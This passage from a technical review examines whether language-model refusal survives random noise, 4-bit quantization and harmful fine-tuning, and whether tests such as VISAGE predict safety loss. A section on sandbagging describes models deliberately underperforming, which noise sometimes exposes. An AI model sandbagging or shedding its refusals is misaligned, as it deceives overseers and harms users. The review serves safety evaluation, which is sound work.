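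Real models probably lie between these extremes. Kaya's random controls on Llama-3.2-3B varied more than the limited number of prompts could explain, which suggests that margins move together to some extent.

### Activation noise

Shahani and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer at each forward pass, rather than to the weights. They gave the models harmful instructions that chat models usually refuse, and used Llama Guard 2 to label the replies. Unsafe replies became more common in most of the models, with p-values below 0.001 over 12 trials. The largest increase was 27%, presumably in percentage points, since at least one model started at about 1%.

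Those numbers partly reflect how the researchers chose the noise. They first tested each model at several noise scales and kept the range in which the score differed significantly from the original's while the replies were still readable. Since they picked noise levels that change the score, significant changes are to be expected. The experiment is still good evidence that such a range exists in many models, which is worrying because a model in that range writes readable text and refuses less. It can't show how wide the range is or how likely an accidental disturbance is to fall within it.

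Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no such range. As the noise increased, its output went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or nothing. Shahani and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmlessness embedded refusal more deeply in this model. That is possible, but Qwen2.5 was also pretrained on more than twice as much data as Qwen2, and it is only one model.

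Model size didn't predict resilience. Gemma 7B was less resilient than Gemma 2B, while Gemma-2 27B did much better. This is some reason not to rely on Peng and colleagues' single comparison of a 7B and a 13B model.

Liu and colleagues also tried activation noise. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a comparison with weight noise at nearly equal task accuracy gives no clear winner:

| Noise | Task accuracy | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
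|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, α = 0.08 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Weight, σ = 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

At α = 0.10, ASR as measured by the HarmBench classifier reached 25.7%, higher than at any level of weight noise on this model, but task accuracy was also lower, at 56.9%.

The two groups' results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct seem to conflict. Shahani and colleagues found it more sensitive to noise than other models of similar size, whereas Liu and colleagues found that ASR changed by less than two points under every judge up to α = 0.10. The prompts may explain the difference. If a model refuses nearly every request before noise is added, as on Shahani and colleagues' set, noise can only push replies towards compliance. The unperturbed Qwen2 complied with 30% of the HarmBench requests, so noise could push replies in both directions and leave the total almost unchanged.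 The noise scales also differ, so the two results may not cover the same amounts of noise.

### Does noise act selectively on trained behaviour?

Shahani and colleagues had reason to expect refusal to fail first, because developers add it late, through small adjustments to a model that already has most of its abilities. Noise might disrupt refusal and leave those abilities intact. The idea comes partly from work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights of sandbagging models could restore their performance.

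This result is surprising because noise normally lowers scores. Random damage is very unlikely to produce correct answers to written maths problems, so the model must already have had the ability. But the effect is inconsistent. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small reproduction, used a prompt to make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct underperform on a sample of GSM8K problems. As the noise in the weights increased, accuracy rose for some random seeds and not for others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) gave detection methods a harder test, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding their abilities and another team tries to identify them. Noise was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging in that test.

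Even when noise improves a sandbagging model's performance, the result is weak evidence about refusal. In the reproduction, the model underperformed because the prompt told it to, so the noise disrupted its instruction-following rather than a specially trained habit. A simpler explanation for why noise weakens both behaviours is that the scores start near their minimum, since the sandbagging model gets almost every problem wrong and the refusing model has an ASR near zero. Any disturbance that changes either score will therefore tend to raise it, which looks like the exposure of a hidden ability or the loss of a safeguard.

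Other results count against selectivity. Chat models learn to follow instructions largely after pretraining, yet Badkur and Dak's noisy Llama kept far more of its IFEval score than of its GSM8K score, though accidental passes on IFEval may explain part of the gap. Shahani and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on GSM8K, varying the number of training passes and the number of distinct examples. The better-trained versions scored higher without noise, but all versions scored in the same range under strong noise. So an ability learned in fine-tuning can be fragile too, and more training of the same kind didn't protect it under strong noise.

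In their third experiment, Shahani and colleagues gave 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition to a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It solved four without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 under mild noise, and an average of 0.8 at σ = 0.008. They stress that its reasoning kept its structure even when the arithmetic went wrong. But the model gave unsafe replies to 71% of the harmful prompts even without noise, so the experiment can't show that noise damages refusal before reasoning. The same test on a model that initially refused more often could have supported selectivity.

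### Is refusal more fragile than capability?

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, since they report both properties for the same models at the same levels of weight noise. The result of the comparison depends on how one expresses the loss.

At σ = 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct loses 7.8 points of task accuracy, which is 21% of its performance above chance if guessing averages about 30% on those tasks. Over the same step, the share of requests that do not get a harmful reply falls from 89.3% to 83.3% by the HarmBench classifier, a loss of 7%. The loss is 15% by Llama Guard 3 and 17% by the phrase check. Qwen2-7B-Instruct loses about 23% of its capability, while its share of safe replies falls by 12% by Llama Guard 3 and 10% by the phrase check, and rises by the HarmBench classifier. By this measure, refusal holds up better than capability in both models under all three judges.

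Counting harmful replies instead reverses the result for Llama. They become 1.6 times as common by the HarmBench classifier, 2.1 times by the phrase check and 2.7 times by Llama Guard 3, while no capability score changes by a similar factor. The rate of harmful replies matters to anyone who expects a steady stream of harmful requests, because it determines how many dangerous answers the model gives. But its relative increase is a poor measure of how firmly training has fixed refusal in the weights, since even a small loss of refusals looks large next to a starting rate of 10%.

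The claim that random noise generally damages refusal more easily than capability has little support. Peng and colleagues' contrast between a sudden loss of refusal and a gradual loss of capability could come from their choice of prompts and scales, and Badkur and Dak's contrast in variability could come from a low base rate. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that some noisy models still write fluently but comply with requests that the original model refused. Peng and colleagues print an example of this, and Shahani and colleagues found noise levels that had this effect in most of the models they tested.

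How often random noise stops a model from refusing but leaves it working is still an open question. Peng and colleagues report rates along a few directions, and Liu and colleagues report one draw or an average of about three, so neither gives the share of draws with this result. Finding that share would require an audit like the earlier worked example, run on a real model.

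## Rounding error compared with random noise of the same size

If random-noise results also held for quantized copies, one test could cover every 4-bit copy whose rounding error is about as large as the noise. To check this for refusal, Kaya found two 4-bit copies whose behaviour had shifted, then perturbed the original models with random errors as large as the rounding errors. The random errors shifted behaviour in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. A noise test can therefore show that perturbations of a given size sometimes change refusal, but not how rounding affected refusal in a particular copy.

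### Two copies that shifted in opposite directions

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their default 4-bit copies, both with the opening of the reply fixed in advance and with the model writing the opening. He registered his main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they apply to, which gave him less freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. But the register is a series of dated commits in a private repository, so readers have to ask him for the history.

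With the opening fixed, only Qwen2.5-3B shifted. According to the judge, its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points (6.0 to 33.4).

The second interval is so wide because Kaya labelled only random samples of the pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. He labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had called one reply harmful and the other harmless. In 34 of them only the 4-bit copy's reply was harmful, and in 9 only the original's. That difference of 25 pairs, out of 562 prompts, accounts for 4.4 of the 19.4 points. One of the random samples used 25 pairs to represent the 393 prompts on which the judge found no harm in either reply. A net difference of about five pairs in that sample would supply most of the other 15 points. The 19.4 figure is therefore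 a rough estimate, but the direction of the shift is fairly secure, since Llama Guard 3 also found a rise, of 11.0 points.

When the models wrote their own openings, Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way. It complied with 45.0% of the prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points (6.2 to 14.0) when calculated from the unrounded rates. Kaya first saw this drop on 200 development prompts and confirmed it on 400 new ones. On the development prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit copy had also seemed to comply 10.0 points more often than the original, but on the new prompts the rise was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

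Neither shift appeared in the other setting. Llama's was 0.0 points with the opening fixed, and Qwen2.5-3B's was −2.3 points with the opening free. Testing in only one setting would have found one shift and missed the other.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results either. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered every model's likelihood more than the default format did, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour with a fixed opening almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop in likelihood of the three models at 4 bits, but the largest shift when the opening was free.

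### Copies with the same amount of error

Two explanations remained. Each model might respond in its own characteristic way to any perturbation as large as 4-bit rounding, or the particular pattern of the rounding error might matter. To separate them, Kaya took each weight matrix W that the quantizer rounds and subtracted it from its rounded version to get the rounding error E. In the median matrix, the norm of E was 9.4% of the norm of W for Qwen2.5-3B and 9.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, which supports the earlier estimate of 9%. He then built several 16-bit models:

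1. **Exact error:** W + E. This checks that adding the error to a 16-bit model reproduces the behaviour of the real 4-bit copy.
2. **Shuffled error:** E with its values moved to other weights in the same group of 64. The error values stay the same but no longer match the weights that produced them.
3. **Gaussian noise:** the control described earlier, matched to the norm of E row by row.
4. **Mirrored error:** W − E, which is the same size as the real error with every sign reversed.
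5. **Scaled error:** W + ½E and W + 2E.

If the direction of the shift depended only on the size of the error, the shuffled, Gaussian and mirrored errors should all have shifted a given model the same way as the real rounding error. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening fixed | Llama-3.2-3B, opening free |
|---|---|---|
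| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Exact error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random controls averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and both intervals include zero. The real copies differed from those averages by +5.8 points (3.0 to 8.7) and −9.1 points (−12.3 to −5.9). Under Kaya's decision rule, both shifts therefore counted as specific to the rounding error.

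The mirrored error gives a second way to see this. Let s(a) be the shift after adding a times the rounding error. Damage that depends only on size should be the same at a = 1 and a = −1, so the shift splits into two parts:

size part = [s(1) + s(−1)] / 2

sign part = [s(1) − s(−1)] / 2

For Qwen2.5-3B, the size part is +1.6 points and the sign part is +4.6. For Llama-3.2-3B, they are −3.3 and −7.0. The intervals for both sign parts exclude zero, although neither mirrored model differs significantly from its original when tested alone. Most of each shift therefore reverses when the sign of the error is reversed. The results for scaled errors are consistent with this, since the shift changes almost linearly from the mirrored error to the doubled one.

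### Is rounding error unusual, or just one more draw?

Kaya's rule compares the real rounding error with the average of the random errors, which rules out a general effect of size. But a single random error can also be far from that average, so these controls don't show that rounding has a special structure that affects refusal.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the real shift is less than two standard deviations from the mean of the six random shifts. A t-test of whether the real shift could be a seventh draw from the same distribution gives p ≈ 0.15 for Llama and p ≈ 0.05 for Qwen2.5-3B. Even these p-values overstate the evidence, because Kaya ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where the real copy had already shifted. Plain noise can also shift a model, as one of the Gaussian draws raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points (2.2 to 10.8).

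A few results suggest that rounding errors may have something in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, shuffled errors lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, while Gaussian noise raised it by 2.5, though three draws of each are too few to establish a difference. Shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group of weights and keeps the largest errors in the same groups, and Gaussian noise does neither. Llama's MXFP4 copy complied 16.0 points less often than the original, even though its error was almost perpendicular to the default error (a median cosine of 0.07). A copy made with GPTQ, which uses sample text to choose its rounding, complied 5.2 points less often, but AWQ, which also uses sample text, showed no such drop (+1.0 points).

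Someone who has to approve a quantized copy doesn't need to know whether its rounding error behaves like an ordinary draw of random noise. Even if it does, a noise test only describes the distribution of possible shifts in refusal rate. The test might show that shifts of 5 points are common at this noise size, which is a good reason to test the copy itself, but it can't show whether the copy's refusal rate rose or fell.

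### What a noise model leaves out

Two papers that Kaya cites suggest that the threshold model from the section on random noise describes quantization poorly. In that model, a refusal breaks when noise with mean zero pushes its margin m, the language model's preference for a refusing opening, below zero. Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization*, compared the effects of random weight noise and real 4-bit error on the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted too few changes from refusal to compliance, and the refusals that broke were the ones with the smallest margins at full precision. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which decisions low-bit quantization breaks, and how to predict them*, studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks margins by different amounts for different kinds of decision. *Sirius-Tiamat*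 (2026) describes their proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

Shrinkage alone can't change the reply of a model that always picks the likeliest token, because a smaller positive margin is still positive. It matters when there is noise as well. Suppose that quantization turns m into λm + b + ε, where λ is the shrinkage, b is a shift shared by all requests and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Then

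probability that a refusal breaks = Φ(−(λm + b)/s).

In an illustrative case with a margin of 4 nats and s = 2, noise alone (λ = 1, b = 0) breaks 2.3% of refusals. If the margins also shrink by a quarter, 6.7% break. A shared shift of 1 nat towards compliance has the same effect as this shrinkage, while a shift of 1 nat towards refusal lowers the share to 0.6%. A test that assumes plain noise could therefore underestimate the damage from rounding by a factor of about three, or overestimate it by a factor of nearly four.

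Shrinkage and a shared shift have different effects on requests that the original model answers. Shrinkage moves their negative margins towards zero, so some of those replies turn into refusals. A shift towards compliance makes such changes less likely. Llama-3.2-3B originally complied with 45% of the prompts when it wrote its own opening, so it had nearly as many negative margins as positive ones. Shrinkage should therefore have produced changes in both directions, but 54 prompts changed away from compliance and only 13 towards it. A shared shift towards refusal seems a better explanation, though nobody has measured the margins for this copy.

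Researchers have tested the noise model more thoroughly on models that choose the better of two replies. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that the noise model works as a conservative guide for reward models, which give each reply a score. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the changed choices had an original margin within two standard deviations of the quantization noise. The noise model did worse for ordinary language models used as judges, underestimating the changes in two of six cases. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of choices would change, but 37.6% did. Some of the changed choices had margins of three to five standard deviations, where Gaussian noise should change almost no choices.

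Noise is an unreliable substitute for rounding in capability tests too. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with random noise of equal power on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 79.9% after rounding and about 68% with each of two noise draws. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 38.6% and 33.4% with the two noise draws, and its score after rounding fell between them. The researchers looked for a weight statistic that would separate the two kinds of error and found none.

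### Good quality scores with less refusal

In practice, people approve a quantized copy by checking its quality, and rarely use noise. That check can miss a change in compliance. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the rounding error already complied 5.8 points less often than the original, but it lost only 0.005 nats of likelihood per token, which Kaya thinks is probably too little for a perplexity check to detect.

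As a perturbation gets smaller, its effect on likelihood shrinks faster than its effect on refusal. Likelihood loss grows roughly with the square of the error, while the shifts in refusal grew roughly in proportion to it, so halving the error should cut the loss to about a quarter and the shift to about half. In Qwen2.5-3B, the loss fell to 23% of its previous level and the shift to 44%. In Llama-3.2-3B, they fell to 13% and 56%.

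In Llama's case the undetected change was towards refusal. Liu and colleagues found a more worrying one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rounding the weights to 4 bits while keeping 16-bit activations (W4A16) raised perplexity only from 8.28 to 9.03, but ASR rose by 10.3 points as measured by the HarmBench classifier, 10.0 by Llama Guard 3 and 9.5 by the phrase check. The three increases are similar, so incoherent replies are an unlikely cause. When they also rounded the activations to 4 bits, HarmBench ASR rose by 15.0 points, but average task accuracy fell by 11.7 points, so a capability test would have caught the problem.

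Their mildest weight noise reduced capability more than this rounding did but raised ASR less. This is only weak evidence that rounding damages refusal more than noise does, because it compares one rounding error with what seems to be a single draw of noise. Kaya's random controls for Llama-3.2-3B differed from each other by almost 14 points.

The same problem can arise without any change to the weights. To save memory, some software quantizes the KV cache, which stores intermediate values for tokens the model has already processed. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Testing the quantized weights with an ordinary cache would not reveal this loss, so the test has to use the same cache settings as the deployed model.

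### An audit of 51 combinations

Kadadekar asked whether a quality check can replace a safety test. His audit covers 51 combinations of six models and several formats. Forty are files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary computers. The other eleven are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. His main quality scores measure how closely the model's text resembles a reference text and how coherent it is.

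He calls a copy a **hidden danger** if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points, and seven of them were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies. Two examples, with quality measured by a similarity score called BERTScore:

| Copy | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
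|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 points | −68.18 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 points | −22.73 points |

The second example is more convincing. Rounding to 4 bits is unlikely to improve a model's writing, so a rise of 8.49 points suggests that something else about the replies changed, such as their length or format. Such a change could raise a similarity score even if the model had become less useful.

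Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the different copies of each model. Each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety scores correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Chance alone would produce roughly this result, so it isn't strong evidence of a complicated relationship. If two scores are unrelated, all six models will show the same sign only about 3% of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairs should have mixed signs. His practical conclusion still holds, because a quality score unrelated to refusal can't replace a refusal test.

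He proposes a screening index based on how the wording of refusals changes. It marked 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk, and none of those was a hidden danger or a near miss. But the format label does almost as well by itself. Every hidden danger and the one near miss used AWQ, GPTQ or one of the two lowest-precision GGUF formats, so testing every copy in those formats would also catch all ten and leave 22 copies as low risk. Computing the index also requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, and a tester who has those replies can simply label them.

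### Why looking inside the model didn't help

If a measurement of the model's internal state could predict loss of refusal, testers would not have to generate and judge replies. Kadadekar tried four such measurements on the AWQ and GPTQ copies and their full-precision originals. Neither uncertainty about the first token of the reply (p = 0.61) nor a measure of how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy distinguished the hidden dangers from the other copies. *Technical Report 146*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that AWQ made models less certain of the first token and GPTQ made them more certain, although both produced hidden dangers.

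His third measurement compared each copy's refusal direction, a direction in the activations that earlier research had linked to refusal, with the original model's. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. For the fourth, he identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons in both dangerous and harmless copies. With only eleven quantized copies, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship, but it gives no reason to rely on any of these measurements.

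Kaya had slightly more success with the refusal direction. He measured how far the model's state lay along this direction just before the reply. The 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal (−0.80) and Llama-3.2-3B slightly towards it (+0.13), which matches how their behaviour changed. The mirrored error moved each model the opposite way. However, one draw of Gaussian noise moved Qwen2.5-3B almost as far from refusal (−0.66) with little change in its replies. The real 4-bit copy moved even further (−1.42) in the setting where its behaviour did not change. Doubling Llama's error moved its state away from refusal even though its replies became less compliant.

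Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found a similar mismatch. They measured how strongly words related to danger and refusal appear in a model's internal state before it replies, and how well this separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Rounding Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits lowered the separation from 0.895 to about 0.854, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. The researchers suggest that this signal could reveal hidden fragility before behaviour changes. That may be true, but they would have to show that models with a weaker signal later fail on harder prompts.

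### Where the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both found that Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's 4-bit format, changed refusal rates little. Across six models, Kadadekar found no change larger than 2.7 points by his judge's labels. Kaya's two Q4_K_M copies shifted by −1.2 and +2.5 points, neither significant. Q4_K_M's extra storage doesn't explain the small shift for Qwen2.5-3B, because another copy of that model with the same 5 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points. The format still changed 15.8% and 11.5% of Kaya's labels, in directions that nearly cancelled, and Kadadekar's safety checks rejected one of his six copies. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), which tested two models built to make decisions, found that Q4_K_M changed more decisions than restarting the software, regrouping requests or switching to another program did.

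For Llama-3.2-3B the two audits disagree sharply.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Result with AWQ | 22.7 points less refusal | 1.0 point more compliance (−3.0 to +4.8) |
| Result with GPTQ | 20.9 points less refusal | 5.2 points less compliance |
| Prompts | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | Jailbreaks |
| Software for the copies | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
| Software for the original | Apparently Ollama | mlx-lm |
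| Score | Apparently a refusal-phrase matcher | A judge that reads the whole reply |

The prompts probably account for only part of the gap. Kaya's default 4-bit copy of this model complied with 4.4% of 562 plain harmful requests, compared with 6.4% for the original, but he didn't run his AWQ copy on them. The copies also differ. AWQ and GPTQ are methods rather than fixed formats, so two programs that use different sample text or settings will produce different rounding errors. If the shift depends on the particular rounding error, two AWQ copies of one model could easily behave differently.

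Scoring could also explain part of the difference. The largest refusal losses in Kadadekar's list of hidden dangers are bigger than any change in his judge's scores for the same formats, so the listed losses don't come from the judge and presumably come from his phrase matcher. The matcher would count an evasive or garbled reply as a lost refusal, while Kaya's judge would not count it as compliance. But when Kadadekar had a second language model relabel the replies, all ten copies he had flagged stayed in their categories, so scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

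A more serious concern is that Kadadekar may have run his AWQ and GPTQ models in a different program from their baselines. His counts imply that the baselines were GGUF files, which he ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Small differences in arithmetic between programs can't explain a loss of 20 points. Kaya found no significant difference between two programs at full precision when he sent both exactly the same tokens, and *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found that switching programs changed fewer decisions than 8-bit rounding did. But refusal could change a great deal if only one program added the chat template or system prompt, as Peng and colleagues saw when they removed a system prompt from Mistral. Such a difference might also explain why the internal measurements looked normal in copies that had lost most of their refusals. This is a guess, but it would take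 little compute to run the full-precision Llama-3.2-3B in the program used for the AWQ copy and see whether it still refuses.

Other audits don't settle which pattern is typical. Prosvirnin and colleagues made 4-bit copies of six models with NF4, another common format, and the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of them and fell by at most 2.9 points. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantized variants by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) in which no method was consistently the safest. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models for social bias rather than refusal and found that up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased while the total bias score stayed the same.

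All this evidence is limited. Kaya and Kadadekar each wrote a preprint alone, and neither tested a model larger than the 7-billion-weight class. Language models or phrase matchers produced nearly all the labels, and Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as one of the models it judged. He checked it against human labels only in the test with a fixed opening, where it undercounted harm. He recommends using 8-bit copies where memory allows, because none of his shifted significantly after correction, and comparing every 4-bit copy directly with the original.

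## Random noise compared with directed changes to the weights

A model can keep refusing after a large random change to its weights but stop after a directed change, such as fine-tuning, that is many times smaller. A short calculation shows how large this gap can be in a model with billions of weights.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

Let f(θ) be a smooth measure of how poorly the model refuses, such as its average loss on safe replies to harmful requests. ASR itself won't work here, because it stays constant under tiny changes to the weights and then jumps when a reply flips. Near the trained weights,

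f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The gradient g gives the slope of f with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀHu is the curvature of f in that direction.

Let δ = ρv, where v is standard Gaussian noise on all d weights. The linear term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to point up or down the slope. The noise on different weights is independent, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute to the average of the quadratic term. Their sum is the trace, tr(H), so f rises by about ½ρ² tr(H) on average. This estimates the robustness gap that Liu and colleagues define.

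The noise has a norm of almost exactly ρ√d. Someone who can choose the direction of a change with that norm could align it with the gradient g, which raises the linear term to ρ√d‖g‖, or with the direction of largest curvature, λmax, which raises the quadratic term to ½ρ²dλmax.

| Term | Gaussian noise, on average | Directed change of the same norm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | ρ√d‖g‖ |
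| Quadratic | ½ρ² tr(H) | ½ρ²dλmax |

The sum of the two worst-case terms is an upper limit, since one direction will rarely maximise both. The trace equals the sum of the curvatures along any d perpendicular directions, so tr(H)/d is the average curvature. The worst quadratic term is therefore larger than the average one by a factor equal to the largest curvature divided by the average curvature.

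### The numbers for 8 billion weights

With 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000. The noise typically has a total norm of 89,000ρ but a component of only size ρ along any direction the tester picks before drawing it. Noise with 10% of the weights' norm therefore moves the weights along that direction by only about a millionth of their norm, whereas a directed change of the same size can move them the full 10% along it.

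The linear term differs by the same factor. One draw of noise typically raises or lowers f by about ρ‖g‖, while a directed change of the same norm could raise it by up to 89,000 times as much.

For the quadratic term, suppose f has the same upward curvature λ in 1,000 directions and is flat in all others. The trace is then 1,000λ.

1. The average rise is ½ρ² × 1,000λ, or 500ρ²λ.
2. The worst rise is ½ρ² × 8 billion × λ, or 4 billion ρ²λ.
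3. The worst is therefore 8 million times the average.

This damage grows with the square of the norm, so a directed change can do as much damage as the noise with only about 1/2,800 (1/√8,000,000) of its norm. For example, noise at 10% of the weights' norm would do about as much damage as a directed change at 0.0035%.

Testing more random draws doesn't close this gap. In the example, the quadratic damage has a standard deviation of only about 4.5% of its mean (√(2/1,000)), so nearly all draws do similar damage. The chance that a draw has even a thousandth of its length along a chosen direction is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. Even a billion clean draws would therefore be no evidence about the worst case, although 59 support a claim about random noise of that size.

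### Where the approximation fails

The formulas assume small changes. They hold up fairly well for random noise, as the perplexities that Liu and colleagues measured rose almost exactly as a square law predicts, up to noise of perhaps 30% of the weights' norm. They fail much sooner in the worst case. If random noise raised f by 0.02 nats per token, the worst-case rise in the example would be 160,000 nats, but a model that guesses evenly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.8 nats. The factor of 8 million is therefore better used to estimate how much smaller a directed change can be for the same damage, rather than to predict the damage at equal norm.

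The trace can also be small even when some directed changes are dangerous, because upward and downward curvatures cancel in it. If f curves up strongly in some directions and down equally strongly in others, random noise will leave it unchanged on average, but a directed change could still raise it a lot.

A rise in f can also leave ASR unchanged for a while, since a refusal in the threshold model from the section on random noise breaks only when its margin falls below zero. The linear term can matter more than the average suggests, because linear effects cancel out in an average over random draws. Kaya's mirrored rounding errors moved refusal in the opposite direction from the real ones, as a linear term would.

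### Does a high VISAGE score predict safety after fine-tuning?

In 2024, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on small sets of harmful examples and compared the results with each model's VISAGE score, the average safety margin along random directions. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
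|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Both models had safety basins, and both lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on ten examples. Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that VISAGE can measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance, because LLaMA2 had the higher score and the lower ASR at every step.

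That is weak evidence for a predictor. With two models, a useless score would rank them correctly half the time. The difference after ten examples is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The original ASRs predict the same order without any perturbation test. Even if the ranking is real, a 12-point gap in VISAGE corresponds to losing 85% of refusals rather than 89%, which would hardly affect a decision to release the weights.

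*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for another pair of models. Qwen-2.5-7B started with a higher VISAGE score than LLaMA-3.1-8B (78.5 compared with 67.7), but it also had a higher ASR (12.7% compared with 9.8%) after fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Qwen's ASR was also higher when the researchers chose the examples by gradient size instead. However, they set the range of perturbations separately for each model, so the two VISAGE scores may not be on the same scale.

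In a longer experiment in the same paper, the models learned four tasks one after another. Without protection, ASR averaged 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for LLaMA, the order VISAGE would predict. ASR varied widely between stages, so some of this difference may be noise. But if both orders are real, no single score computed from the original weights can predict both, because the risk also depends on the training data.

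The choice of data also mattered within each model. For Qwen, fine-tuning on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients raised ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%, while 3,000 with mid-sized gradients raised it only to 5.8%. Peng and colleagues found a larger effect. When they mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, LLaMA2's ASR stayed at 0.2% and Vicuna's was 1.3%, even though they trained on the mixture for twice as many passes. Measurements in random directions before fine-tuning give no information about which of these datasets someone will use.

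### Basins that depend on direction

Peng and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging a model out of its safety basin. They could not plot this along random directions, because the path of fine-tuning is almost perpendicular to any random direction and would hardly show up. Instead, they plotted the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights. The model moved further along this line after each pass through the data until it left the basin. The distance to the basin's edge therefore depends on the direction in which the weights change.

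Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured that distance in two learned directions. Their alignment direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.

Their harmful direction, d_harm, is the change in the weights produced by fine-tuning on harmful data. They define a **narrow safety basin** as the set of points (α, β) at which

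S(θ + αd̂_aligned + βd̂_harm) ≤ S_threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁, |β| ≤ ε₂ and ε₁ much larger than ε₂.

Here S is a score such as ASR, the hats mark normalised directions, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest changes allowed in each direction. The researchers then measured how far they could move the weights of each of three models before the model became unsafe.

| Model | Tolerance along d_aligned | Tolerance along d_harm | Ratio |
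|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call these values relative tolerances. If they are fractions of the weights' norm, as in Peng and colleagues' plots, then a change of 0.5% to 1.5% in the harmful direction is enough to make these models unsafe. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights by about 9%, which is 6 to 20 times as much, but in Kaya's tests of other models it usually changed refusal by a few points.

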